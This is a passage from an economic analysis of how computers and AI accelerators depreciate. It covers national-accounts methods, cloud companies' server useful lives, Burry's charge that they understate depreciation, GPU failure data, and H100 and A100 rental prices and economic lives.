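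- **Market value.** They count machines. The owner had the equivalent of one new machine and now has the equivalent of half of one, worth 0.5 × $48,000 = $24,000. Depreciation is 50 percent.
- **Efficiency units.** They count capital by what it can do. The owner had 100 units of speed and still has 100, now worth 100 × $240 = $24,000. Depreciation is zero, and the whole loss is revaluation.

Each method values the chip correctly on its own, but combining them produces an error. If statisticians count the stock in efficiency units but apply the 50 percent depreciation rate, they record 50 units at $240 each, or $12,000, which is half of what the chip would sell for. The lower price per unit already reflects the new chip's improvement, and the 50 percent rate subtracts it again. Whelan credits Oliner with showing that investment measured in quality-adjusted units needs a depreciation rate that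 leaves out quality improvements.

BEA made a version of this mistake around 2000, when it took a depreciation rate of about 40 percent for computers from the aerospace appraisal. The appraisal was done for tax purposes and so had to measure the whole fall in resale value, which meant that BEA's rate included revaluation. Oulton thought the same evidence supported a rate of about 30 percent. But he calculated that a rate of 31.5 percent would have reduced computer depreciation only from 0.61 to 0.57 percent of GDP, so double counting explains very little of the gap between GDP and NDP.

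### Why some obsolescence still counts

Obsolescence causes some depreciation even in efficiency units. In 1997, BEA's depreciation rates for most computing equipment were between 27 and 35 percent a year after adjusting for quality, while most other equipment had rates below 20 percent. Whelan doubts that physical wear could explain the high computing rates, because they were estimated from IBM equipment sold with maintenance contracts, under which IBM repaired or replaced worn parts.

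Whelan argues that companies retire computers that still work because they cost money to run and support. Buyers anticipate this and pay less for a machine with only a few years left. When Whelan fitted a model of this kind to the evidence for mainframes, the best fit had no physical decay and annual support costs of 17 percent of the purchase price.

Running costs change the example in the same way. Suppose the chip costs $5,000 a year to run. It earns $36,000 in its first year and half as much each year after that, because newer chips keep lowering the price of computing. Its owner retires it after three years because it would earn only $4,500 in the fourth, less than it costs to run. The next table ignores interest and gives amounts in thousands of dollars.

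| Age | Units of speed | Earnings next year, after running costs | Market value | Price of the same speed bought new | Value as share of new price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 31 | 48 | 48 | 100% |
| 1 year | 100 | 13 | 17 | 24 | 71% |
| 2 years | 100 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 33% |
| 3 years | 100 | retired | 0 | 6 | 0% |

The owner loses $31,000 in the first year. Revaluation accounts for $24,000 of this, because the same speed now costs half as much. The other $7,000 is depreciation, because a new chip of the same speed would have a longer working life left. Depreciation speeds up as retirement approaches, even though the chip never slows down.

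Whelan illustrates the difference between the productive stock and the wealth stock with light bulbs that burn at full power for exactly ten years. A company that buys 100 bulbs a year has 1,000 burning, all equally bright. These 1,000 bulbs are the productive stock, which determines output. Because most of them have less time left than a new bulb, they are worth only about as much as 650 new ones. That value is the wealth stock, which BEA calculates.

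Economists who use the wealth stock to explain output will therefore underestimate what computers contribute. Whelan estimated that in 1997 the productive stock exceeded the wealth stock by 44 percent for PCs and 72 percent for mainframes. Using the productive stock raised the estimated contribution of computers to business output growth in 1996–98 from 0.57 to 0.82 percentage points a year. After adding productivity gains in computer manufacturing, Whelan attributed more than half of the period's growth in output per hour to computers.

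Efficiency units also have critics. Many office workers in the 1990s complained that they used a quarter of their old PC's capacity and a tenth of their new one's. Triplett answered that buyers had paid for the capacity and that some of it made computers easier to use. This is a good defense of efficiency units as a measure of what companies bought, but it is less convincing as evidence that twice the speed was worth twice as much to the user.

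None of this refutes Baker or Spant. In its third year, the chip in the table still does 100 units of work an hour, and GDP should include all of it. But the chip will soon need replacing, and a measure of sustainable consumption should subtract that loss. The reply does rule out treating the whole fall in a used chip's price as depreciation. In the first year of the example, doing so would subtract $31,000 from GDP instead of $7,000.

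### What lasted after 2000

US productivity kept growing after the boom ended. Output per hour rose by 2 percent over the four quarters of 2001, much more than is usual in a recession, and it grew quickly until about 2004. By then many of the computers from 1999 had been replaced, at lower prices for the same performance, so the gains evidently didn't depend on the original machines.

Some of the durable value was probably in things the accounts mostly left out. Whelan cites a survey by the consultancy Gartner, which found that companies spent $2.30 on technical staff and consultants for every dollar they spent on computer hardware in 1998. Companies also paid for training and reorganized their work around the new systems. The resulting knowledge could outlast several generations of hardware, although it too loses value when systems change.

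Fiber-optic cable lasted much longer than computers, which were not worth running once processors had improved enough. Telecommunications companies laid far more cable in the late 1990s than they could use, and several went bankrupt. The cable stayed in the ground, and as electronics improved, later owners could increase its capacity by installing better equipment at each end.

BEA's depreciation rates show roughly how much faster computers lost value than cable. Communications equipment, at 11 percent a year, keeps 39 percent of its original value after eight years. PCs, at BEA's later rate of 34 percent, keep 4 percent. The true difference is probably larger, because the rate for communications equipment also covers electronics that age faster than cable. In an AI data center, the accelerators are more like the computers of 1999, while the building and its power connection are more like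 the cable.

An observer in 1999 would have learned little from the net figures then available. BEA was still depreciating PCs at only 11 percent a year, a rate it acknowledged was too low, and it did not count most software as investment until October 1999. The figures revised in 2001 would have been more useful, but even they show NDP growing only somewhat more slowly than GDP in 1999, at 3.55 percent compared with 4.00 percent, and give no sign of the recession two years later.

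Other evidence mattered more than depreciation in judging the boom. An article in Issues in Science and Technology argues that the investment boom could not continue because it depended on unusually fast growth in hours worked. GDP-based figures also contained larger errors than the one caused by leaving out depreciation. According to Dollars & Sense's *Is the "New Economy" More Productive?*, statisticians later cut their estimate of productivity growth in 1999 and 2000 from 3.4 to 2.6 percent, a revision nearly twice as large as the gap between GDP and NDP growth in 1999.

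## How large cloud companies set the useful lives of their servers

When a company buys a server, it spreads the expense over the server's useful life. Large cloud companies generally use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) points out that US accounting rules also allow methods that charge more in the early years.

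Suppose a $40,000 server earns $15,000 a year after running costs and works for six years. The table shows what its owner reports under three different assumptions about its useful life.

| Useful life | Yearly depreciation | Yearly profit during that life | Yearly profit afterwards | Total profit over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13,333 | $1,667 | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 years | $10,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $50,000 |
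| 6 years | $6,667 | $8,333 | – | $50,000 |

A longer useful life moves profit from later years to earlier ones without changing the total or the cash paid. For a single server, the effect reverses within six years. But a company that buys more servers every year always has more young servers than old ones, so a longer life keeps its reported profit higher for as long as its purchases grow. If the owner of that single server has to scrap it after four years, the six-year schedule leaves $13,333 of the cost still to be charged, and the owner must record all of it as a loss at once.

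### Changes in useful lives since 2020

In recent years, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have all lengthened the useful lives they assign to their servers and networking equipment, most of them more than once, according to Cooper (2026) in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an article on the accounting site The Footnotes Analyst. Five or six years is now normal, where three or four used to be common.

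The next table gives dated changes to useful lives at three companies. The Amazon figures come from Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, the Meta figures from Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, and the figures for CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, from Sean (2026), *GPU Depreciation Explained*. The effects are for the first year of each change.

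| Effective | Company | Change in useful life | Stated reason | Depreciation | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Amazon | Servers 4 → 5 years, networking 5 → 6 | Better hardware, software and data-center designs | −$3.6bn | +$2.8bn |
| January 2023 | CoreWeave | Technology equipment 5 → 6 years | – | −$20m (total expenses) | – |
| January 2024 | Amazon | Servers 5 → 6 years | – | −$3.2bn | +$2.5bn |
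| January 2025 | Amazon | Some servers and networking 6 → 5 years | Faster technical development, especially in AI | +$1.4bn | −$1.0bn |
| January 2025 | Meta | Most servers and network assets to 5.5 years | A review of useful lives | −$2.92bn | +$2.59bn |

Meta's extension reduced its 2025 depreciation by about 14 percent, to roughly $18 billion. The full reduction was larger than the table shows, because Meta counted only equipment already in service at the end of 2024.

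The cost of Amazon's cut to useful lives grew during 2025, from $217 million in the first quarter to $392 million in the third, as the company bought more equipment. Amazon also retired some equipment early, and Cooper puts the resulting charges at about $920 million. The early retirements are some evidence that part of Amazon's equipment stopped being useful sooner than the company had expected.

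Amazon and Meta changed their estimates in opposite directions on the same day, but both could be right because US rules define useful life as the period over which a particular company expects to use an asset. *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) notes that chips may wear out faster when a company runs them continuously to train models, and may last longer with better cooling. Amazon also rents computing power to customers who can switch to newer chips elsewhere, while Meta uses its chips for its own products. Competition also influences estimates. According to Behind the Balance Sheet, a newsletter on company accounts, even the most conservative finance chiefs felt pressure to follow rivals that had lengthened server lives.

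Usvyatsky expected companies with six-year server lives to follow Amazon and shorten them for accelerators. Sean's October 2026 table of the latest annual reports shows no sign of this. Alphabet used four years until it lengthened its server lives between 2022 and 2024, and it now generally uses six. CoreWeave also uses six, and Microsoft uses two to six. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reported a further extension in July, but according to Sean, Microsoft's annual report for that fiscal year mentions no recent change in server lives.

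### Burry's charge

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the large cloud companies of understating depreciation, which he called "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that they would understate it by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Buxton Helmsley's *The Useful Life Question* lists his targets as Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle, and reports that he expected Oracle's 2028 earnings to be overstated by 26.9 percent and Meta's by 20.8 percent.

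Burry assumes that accelerators have an economic life of two to three years because Nvidia releases better chips so often, but the companies that own them spread the cost over five or six. Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, quotes the fund manager Jim Morrow, who says companies changed their depreciation schedules to keep their spending out of their reported profits. Morrow holds no long positions in technology shares and would gain if they fell. Roytburg also cites the analyst Richard Jarc, who puts the economic life at one or two years and argues that demand for older chips is high only because investors are subsidizing the price of computing.

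Nvidia replied in a memo to Wall Street analysts that its customers assume useful lives of four to six years because they have seen the chips stay in use that long. Roytburg reports that Oracle declined to comment and Meta didn't respond. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

The technical case for longer lives is that a chip can move to easier work as it ages. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes a chip that first trains new models, then runs finished models for users, and later processes jobs that aren't urgent. Lenders also seem willing to accept long lives. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, reports that accelerators are written down to zero over six years under CoreWeave's credit agreements. This is modest support, since a loan schedule isn't a forecast of what the chips will earn.

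An accusation of fraud is hard to defend on the public evidence. Usvyatsky explains that a change in useful life is a change of estimate, which a company's auditor must approve. It becomes an error only if the original estimate was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time. Usvyatsky also notes that companies chose five- and six-year lives for servers in general, when most contained ordinary processors, and later applied them to machines full of accelerators. A fairer criticism is that companies failed to reconsider those lives as accelerators became a larger share of their servers.

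### Testing the $176 billion

Buxton Helmsley warns against relying on Burry's totals without a model that tracks each year's purchases separately. A simple version is possible using Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which puts the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, with forecasts of about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and $1.2 trillion for 2028. The calculation assumes the following:

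- Half of all capital spending since 2020 has gone on servers and the chips in them.
- Companies depreciate this equipment over six years.
- They charge half a year's depreciation in the year of purchase.

The table shows how much more depreciation companies would report over 2026–28 if they used a shorter life throughout, in billions of dollars.

| True economic life | Spending stays at its 2025 level | Spending follows Vanguard's figures |
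|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 190 | 531 |
| 3 years | 146 | 340 |
| 4 years | 92 | 189 |
| 5 years | 41 | 80 |
| 6 years | 0 | 0 |

Burry's arithmetic seems sound. With lives of two to three years and spending at its 2025 level, the understatement is between $146 billion and $190 billion, a range that includes his prediction of $176 billion. Spending has since almost doubled, so the same assumptions now give two to three times as much. Even a four-year life would now produce a slightly larger understatement than he predicted.

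The result is proportional to the share of spending that goes on servers, so it would be a third higher if that share were two thirds instead of half. Assuming a six-year life for all equipment makes the result somewhat too high, because Meta and Amazon already use shorter lives for some of theirs. Vanguard's group of companies may also differ slightly from Burry's five. The equipment's economic life matters more than any of these, but Burry and his critics disagree about it, and this calculation can't settle the question.

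The Economist estimated that three-year lives would reduce the five companies' yearly pre-tax profits by $26 billion, or about 8 percent, according to Roytburg. The model gives a similar figure for 2025, roughly $28 billion, if spending in 2019 was a little below that of 2020.

The understatement is also temporary unless spending keeps rising. If companies bought the same amount of equipment every year for more than six years, annual depreciation would equal annual purchases whether they assumed a three-year or a six-year life. Reported profits would become too low only if purchases fell for several years, because companies would still be depreciating the larger purchases of the boom after those chips had stopped generating much revenue.

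### Sensible lives under unhelpful rules

Cooper isn't persuaded that the useful lives are unreasonable. One of his reasons is residual value, the amount a company expects to get when it sells an asset. Companies subtract this amount from the asset's cost before calculating depreciation. If a company plans to sell a $40,000 server for $16,000 after three years, it charges $8,000 a year. A company that keeps the same server for six years and then scraps it charges $6,667 a year, only a sixth less, even though the useful life is twice as long.

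Cooper also argues that managers have a reason to be realistic, because if they assume too long a life, they will later have to explain to investors either higher depreciation or a loss on equipment retired early. This incentive may be weaker than Cooper suggests. He concedes that companies often leave such losses out of the adjusted profit figures they emphasize, and managers who benefit from high profits now may have left by the time the losses appear.

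He mainly criticizes two accounting rules. The first, a US rule, lets companies depreciate an asset as a whole instead of depreciating its parts separately. International rules require separate depreciation when a part accounts for a significant share of the cost, as an airliner's engines do. Consider a hypothetical $100,000 installation, with $70,000 of accelerators that last four years and $30,000 of power and cooling equipment that lasts ten. The average life, weighted by cost, is 5.8 years, so six years looks reasonable for the whole installation and gives depreciation of $16,667 a year. Depreciating the parts separately gives $17,500 for the accelerators and $3,000 for the rest, or $20,500 a year for the first four years. The single schedule therefore understates depreciation by 19 percent in those years, even though the estimated life of each part is accurate.

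The second rule is that companies apply a new estimate to future years without correcting earlier ones. Suppose a company depreciates a $40,000 server over six years and decides after three that it will last only four in total. It has already charged $20,000, so it must charge the other $20,000 in the fourth year. If it had estimated four years from the start, it would have charged $10,000 a year. Its reported profits for the first three years therefore stay too high, and its fourth-year profit makes the business look much worse than it was.

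Extending a server's useful life lowers its yearly depreciation. Suppose a company plans to depreciate a $40,000 server over four years, then decides after two years that it will last six. The company spreads the remaining $20,000 over four more years, so yearly depreciation falls from $10,000 to $5,000. That is less than the $6,667 it would have charged with a six-year life from the beginning. The reduction is largest at first and shrinks as older servers reach the end of their original lives. Amazon's results fit this pattern. Its 2024 extension reduced depreciation by $897 million in the first quarter and $760 million in the third, even though Amazon was buying more servers.

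These rules make reported depreciation a poor guide to trends. A sudden rise can mean that chips have started to age faster, or that a company has recognized how fast they were already aging.

### Reconstructing Meta's chips

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026), an accounting professor, used public data to reconstruct Meta's fleet of AI chips and see how much an outsider could learn. He published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have, and because it doesn't rent computing power to others, which makes its accounts easier to interpret.

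Rajgopal concludes that the survival of old chips doesn't prove that a company's depreciation is right or that its investment pays off. He separates three questions that the debate tends to mix: whether a company depreciates its chips too slowly, whether it spends enough to maintain its position, and whether its investment earns more than its cost of capital. For example, a company could choose a sensible useful life for its chips even if buying them was a mistake.

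He also compares several values that people might mean by a chip's worth. The accounts use historical cost, which is what the company paid, minus depreciation to date. A chip bought during a shortage therefore has a higher book value than an identical one bought a year later. Value in use is what the chip will earn inside the company. It is the most relevant measure for the systems that choose Meta's advertisements, but outsiders can't observe it. Exit value is what a buyer would pay, and replacement value is what the same computing capability would cost today. These four values can differ widely for the same chip, so people who disagree about depreciation may simply be using different ones.

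Market prices affect the accounts only when a company writes an asset down, and the US test for this is lenient. A company compares the book value with the cash it expects from using and then selling the equipment, without discounting cash that arrives later. Suppose a chip has a book value of $20,000, would sell for $12,000, and should bring in $5,500 a year for four more years. The expected cash is $22,000, which is more than the book value, so the company records no loss. Companies usually apply the test to groups of assets, so a chip that would fail on its own can pass when grouped with profitable equipment.

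How much a shorter useful life would raise Meta's depreciation depends on the age of its servers. edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* gives the original cost of Meta's servers and network assets as $68.4 billion at the end of 2024 and $98.0 billion a year later. In a rough calculation, depreciating the average of $83.2 billion over 5.5 years gives about $15 billion a year, and over three years about $28 billion. The $13 billion difference is an upper limit, because a three-year schedule would already have fully written off servers more than three years old. If Meta's purchases had been growing as fast as the total cost of these assets did in 2025, about a quarter of the servers would be that old and the difference would shrink to about $6 billion.

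The balance sheet doesn't list servers by year of purchase, so outsiders have to guess their ages. Rajgopal argued in Forbes for a "fleet table" that investors could audit. Such a table would also help national statisticians, who know little more than investors do about the ages of accelerators.

### What the accounts tell someone measuring national growth

Burry's accusation is about profits. Even if he is right, official NDP isn't necessarily too high, because BEA replaces companies' depreciation with its own estimates through the capital consumption adjustment, and it depreciates computers much faster than the companies do. The table compares the share of a server's value that remains under each method.

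| Age | Six-year straight line | Three-year straight line | BEA's rate for PCs, 34% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 83% | 67% | 66% |
| 2 years | 67% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 years | 50% | 0% | 29% |
| 4 years | 33% | 0% | 19% |

If BEA applies something like its PC rate to AI servers, depreciation in the national accounts over the first two years is closer to Burry's assumption than to the companies' assumptions. The comparison is inexact because the companies spread historical cost, while BEA's rate is meant to exclude revaluation. A server's market price could therefore fall faster than any of these columns shows.

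It would also be a mistake to add up the companies' depreciation and treat the total as a national figure:

- The accounts cover data centers in other countries as well as those in the United States.
- They don't show accelerators separately. The usual category is servers and networking equipment, and Daloopa, a financial data company, explains that firms scatter depreciation across several lines of expenses.
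- The same server can have a different life in another company's books. If it passed from Amazon, where it might have a five-year life, to CoreWeave, which uses six, reported depreciation would fall although nothing about the server had changed.
- Some of the computing power a company uses belongs to somebody else. Meta's filing for early 2026, in the SEC's *Commitments and Contingencies*, lists $238 billion of contractual commitments, mostly for rented cloud capacity and continued investment in infrastructure and hardware. The owners of the rented servers record the depreciation.

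The accounts are more useful for judging how much of the spending is net investment. Meta spent about $72 billion on property and equipment in 2025 and recorded about $18 billion of depreciation, so roughly 75 percent of its spending was net investment at book value. Giving its servers a three-year life, in line with Burry's view of chip lives, would add $6 billion to $13 billion of depreciation but still leave 57 to 66 percent of the spending as net investment.

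Part of the reason is that much of the new equipment hadn't started to depreciate. Companies don't charge depreciation on a data center until it enters service, and Meta's construction in progress rose from $26.8 billion to $50.5 billion during 2025. National Law Review puts total construction in progress at the large cloud companies above $100 billion in late 2025. Statisticians and forecasters can use these balances as an early sign of future depreciation. At Amazon's cloud division, depreciation had already risen from $2.8 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

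## What data-center chips earn as they age

Accelerators rarely break in their first few years. Large cloud companies have rented out some models for seven to nine years, but the rents fell much sooner. Four Nvidia chips have been on the market long enough to show both patterns: the P100 and V100 (adopted by cloud companies from about 2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022).

### Stoppages are not replacements

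Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stoppages and GPU memory caused 72. At that combined rate, a hundred chips would cause about nine stoppages a year. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) points out that people often quote this as a 9 percent failure rate.

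A stoppage seldom means a chip has permanently failed. In a training run, thousands of chips work in sync on one calculation, so a fault in one chip can force the whole job to restart. Many memory faults disappear after the restart because the chip switches to a spare row of memory. Meta's staff had to intervene substantially only three times in the 54 days.

Stoppages have also become rarer. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 stoppages a day per 1,000 servers in a later run on 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight chips per server. Part of the improvement came from quickly isolating malfunctioning chips, so the lower rate doesn't show that fewer chips needed replacing.

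Better evidence comes from Delta, a university computing cluster in Illinois whose operators recorded replacements. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) counted 14,821 critical errors on Delta's A100s but only four replacements.

| Chip | Number | Days observed | Replaced | Replacements per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 448 | 895 | 4 | 0.36% |
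| H100 | 608 | 146 | 2 | 0.82% |

With only two H100 replacements in five months, the true replacement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent. Uncorrectable memory errors were about three times as frequent per chip on the H100 as on the A100, so the newer chip may be less durable.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit supercomputer had 27,756 V100s. Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, found that 112 of them, or 0.4 percent, had a double-bit memory error between January 2020 and May 2022. (This is less than half of the five and a half years that Zeoli gives.) The laboratory retired 11 of the 33 chips that had repeated errors. The monthly number of errors did not trend upward, though it probably would have if the chips had been wearing out.

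Commercial chips may be used more heavily than Delta's, where A100s were busy 51 percent of the time and H100s 41 percent. Oles and colleagues found that heavier long-term use made memory errors more likely. But even if 3 percent of chips failed every year, 83 percent would work after six years. The physical life of one to three years that some critics cite traces back to an unnamed Alphabet employee whose identity Tom's Hardware could not verify.

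### When cloud companies retire chips

Google Cloud set September 15, 2026 as the shutdown date for its P100s, nine years after AIwire's *Google Joins Rush to Nvidia Cloud GPUs* (2017) reported their arrival. Microsoft dropped the same chip three years earlier, according to its *Migrate your NCv2 series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*. The difference suggests that the retirement date was more a business decision than a hardware limit.

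Microsoft retired V100s from most of its cloud in September 2025, about eight years after the chip's launch, but kept them in some regions until as late as June 2026. Google's schedule has no shutdown date for the V100 or the A100. A Microsoft moderator, Shekhar (2025), confirmed that Microsoft had not announced one for the A100 either.

These dates overstate how long a typical chip stays in service, because a shutdown date applies to the last machines of a model, and a cloud company may have removed most of the others years earlier. The dates do show that chips can work, and find some customers, for longer than the five or six years that cloud companies assume in their accounts.

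### Rents from 2020 to 2026

The spot rent for an H100, which is the price of using one without a long contract, has fallen by about two thirds since 2023, although it rose during 2026.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8.00 | Market peak |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
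| September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |

These figures come from Zeoli. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites a different index with lower prices, which also fell, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025.

Such disagreements are common because there is no single market price. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised rent of $3.53 an hour, well above the $2.74 in actual transactions. Amazon's price for reserved H100s was $5.97, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Comparing Amazon's price in one year with a small cloud company's in a later year would show a large fall even if neither had changed its prices.

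Spot rental prices for the H100 fell by 22 percent a year between mid-2024 and September 2026. Amazon first rented out the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and Zeoli finds it renting for $1.02 to $1.58 six years later, a fall of 15 to 21 percent a year. The actual decline may be somewhat slower, because the later prices include cheaper providers than Amazon.

An A100 still earns more than it costs to run. Zeoli estimates its running costs at about $0.40 an hour, mostly for space in a data center, so a rent of $1.30 an hour leaves the owner about $0.90. Its economic life has therefore been at least six years.

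### A depreciation rate from two rents on the same date

Following one chip's rent over time mixes depreciation with revaluation. Comparing an older and a newer model on the same date removes changes that affect both equally. If the models were announced n years apart, the yearly rate is

1 − (rent of older chip / rent of newer chip)^(1/n).

Nvidia announced the A100 about 1.9 years before the H100. In September 2026 the A100 rented for around $1.30, the middle of Zeoli's range, and the H100 for $2.75. The A100's rent was therefore 0.47 times the H100's, which works out to 33 percent less for each year of age (0.47^(1/1.9) = 0.67). Across Zeoli's full range of A100 rents, the gap is 25 to 41 percent per year.

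Other pairs give a similar or lower rate. Ornn, which runs a trading platform for computing power, recorded September rents of $3.28 for the H100, $4.56 for the H200 and $6.75 for the B200 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*).

| Older and newer chip | Ratio of rents | Years apart | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and H100 | 0.47 | 1.9 | 33% |
| H100 and B200 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 30% |
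| H100 and H200 | 0.72 | 1.6 | 19% |

A rate calculated from rents on a single date can be misleading. According to the investor Tunguz, the gap between B200 and H200 rents fell to $0.28 an hour in November 2025, when many new chips reached the market at once, and later widened to $1.80. The formula would have given a much lower rate for this pair in November than a few months later.

The rates in the table also reflect the newer chip's greater speed. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), from the reseller Standard Mobile Company, puts the H100's training speed at two to three times the A100's. If it is twice as fast, an H100 does an A100's hourly work for about $1.38, close to the A100's own rent of $1.30. If it is three times as fast, the same work costs $0.92, and the A100 is the more expensive choice. Measured in efficiency units, the older chip's rent therefore shows little or no depreciation,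 as one would expect of a chip that, like Whelan's light bulbs, works as well as it did when new. The A100 has lost some of its remaining life, but an hourly rent doesn't measure that loss.

### From rents to values

A chip's value falls faster than its rent, because running costs stay roughly constant and fewer years of earnings remain. For example, a chip might have running costs of $0.40 and a rent that starts at $4.10 and falls by 18 percent a year, about the middle of the range for the A100. Ignoring interest, its remaining earnings after running costs would fall by an average of 27 percent a year over the first six years. If the rent fell by 25 percent a year instead, that average would be 41 percent. The rent would cover running costs for twelve years in the first case and nine in the second.

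Resale prices are consistent with this. Standard Mobile Company reports that A100s sold for $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023 and $2,800 to $4,500 used in April 2026. The midpoints imply a loss of roughly 35 percent a year, which includes revaluation and any discount buyers demand for used hardware. The 2023 price was also for a model that was already three years old.

The resale price looks oddly low compared with the rent. An A100 that rents for $1.30 an hour and is busy 70 percent of the time earns about $5,500 a year after running costs, which is more than most used A100s cost. Part of the difference is because a card earns nothing without a server and network, and because rents rose after April. Buyers may also have expected high rents to be brief, or doubted that they could keep an old chip busy.

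### Brightman's three-year life

Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, argued in April 2026 that AI hardware has an economic life of about three years. According to his figures, reported in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026), an H100 makes a $36,000 profit in its second year, a 137 percent return, and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth, a −34 percent return.

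Brightman's price assumptions don't fit the rental data. His Advisor Perspectives article, *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, puts H100 rents near $8 in 2024, below $3 in late 2025 and below $1 in early 2026. By Zeoli's figures, spot rents were already down to $4.77 by mid-2024, and one-year contracts cost $2.35 in March 2026. Brightman's early rents are too high and his later ones too low, which makes the chip seem to age faster than it did.

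At 70 percent use, renting at $2.35 an hour instead of $1 adds about $8,300 a year, which would turn the fourth-year loss of $4,400 into a profit of about $3,900. The second-year profit is also hard to reproduce. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 earned $17,800 in its second year, after running costs but before depreciation.

Brightman also uses a stricter test than whether a chip covers its running costs. His percentages imply that the chip was worth about $26,000 in the second year and $13,000 in the fourth, which fits a purchase price of about $33,000 depreciated evenly over five years, or about $6,600 a year. Without that depreciation, the fourth-year loss becomes a gain of about $2,200. Brightman accepts that such a chip stays in service because it covers its operating expenses, so his fourth-year loss means only that the chip no longer earns an adequate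 return on its original price.

The original price matters more for judging the investment. Zeoli's H100 cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network. It earned $32,500 in its first year and paid for itself in about 1.4 years. Later buyers would take longer to recover that cost. The next table assumes the same cost, 70 percent use and a constant rent.

| Rent per hour | Yearly earnings after running costs | Payback period |
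|---|---|---|
| $2.75 | $14,400 | 2.8 years |
| $2.35 | $12,000 | 3.3 years |
| $1.70 | $8,000 | 5.0 years |
| $1.00 | $3,700 | 10.9 years |

At October 2025 rents, a buyer would have needed about five years of rental income to recover the chip's cost. That estimate is probably too short for anyone who buys during a shortage, because rents usually fall as a chip ages.

Assuming that capital lasts three years, Brightman estimates that only $215 billion of the four largest cloud companies' $650 billion of capital spending in 2026 adds to their capital after depreciation. His totals are consistent with charging a full year's depreciation on everything bought in 2026, even equipment that arrives in December. BEA assumes half a year's depreciation on new purchases, which would raise the addition to nearly $300 billion, or 46 percent of spending, with the same three-year life. Applying a three-year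 life to all capital spending also treats buildings and power equipment as if they aged as fast as chips.

### What could lengthen a chip's life

Old chips keep earning when customers can't get enough new ones. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the 2026 jump in demand to coding assistants, open models and new funding for AI companies. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that customers were renting 90 percent of listed A100 capacity in September, up from 74 percent in March. Spot rents rose 20 percent, even though providers offered 13 percent more capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, CoreWeave signed an A100 contract in August that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch.

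Owners can also move old chips to more suitable work. Ornn compared the cost of generating a million tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, on rented chips in constant use. With gpt-oss-120b, which uses only a small part of its network for each token, the A100 cost $0.12 and the H100 $0.27. With an older model that uses its whole network for each token, the A100 cost $0.28 and the H100 $0.26. The first comparison combines tests on different software, and the A100's figure in the second is an estimate. Still, the results show how a slower chip can remain competitive once its rent has fallen far enough.

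Improvements to the programs that run AI models can also raise the output of chips already installed, and Cui and colleagues think that driver upgrades contributed to the H100's lower rate of some hardware errors. But software changes can also end a chip's useful life. Zeoli notes that Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from version 13.0 of CUDA, its programming platform, in August 2025. Owners can keep using older versions, but new programs may not support them.

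Ornn also publishes prices for longer rentals, which it warns are analysts' estimates and not offers that anyone can accept. For the fourth and fifth years of a contract, the implied rent is 74 percent of the current one-month rent for the A100, 47 percent for the H100 and 31 percent for the B200. These figures correspond to rents falling by about 7, 17 and 25 percent a year. If the estimates are roughly right, a chip loses most of its earning power early and then declines slowly.

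### What could shorten it

Nvidia now releases new chips every year, and each generation does more work per watt. This matters most where electricity is limited. Brightman describes a 50-megawatt data center that can't get more power. Replacing its chips with ones that do twice as much work per watt would double its output without using more electricity.

In that data center, the cost of keeping an old chip includes what a new one could earn with the same power. Suppose an old chip earns $0.90 an hour after running costs. A new chip uses twice the power and earns $5.00, of which $2.70 must cover its purchase price. That leaves $2.30, or $1.15 for each of the two old chips it displaces, so the owner would earn more by replacing the old chips even though they are still profitable. If the data center had spare power, the owner would run both old and new chips.

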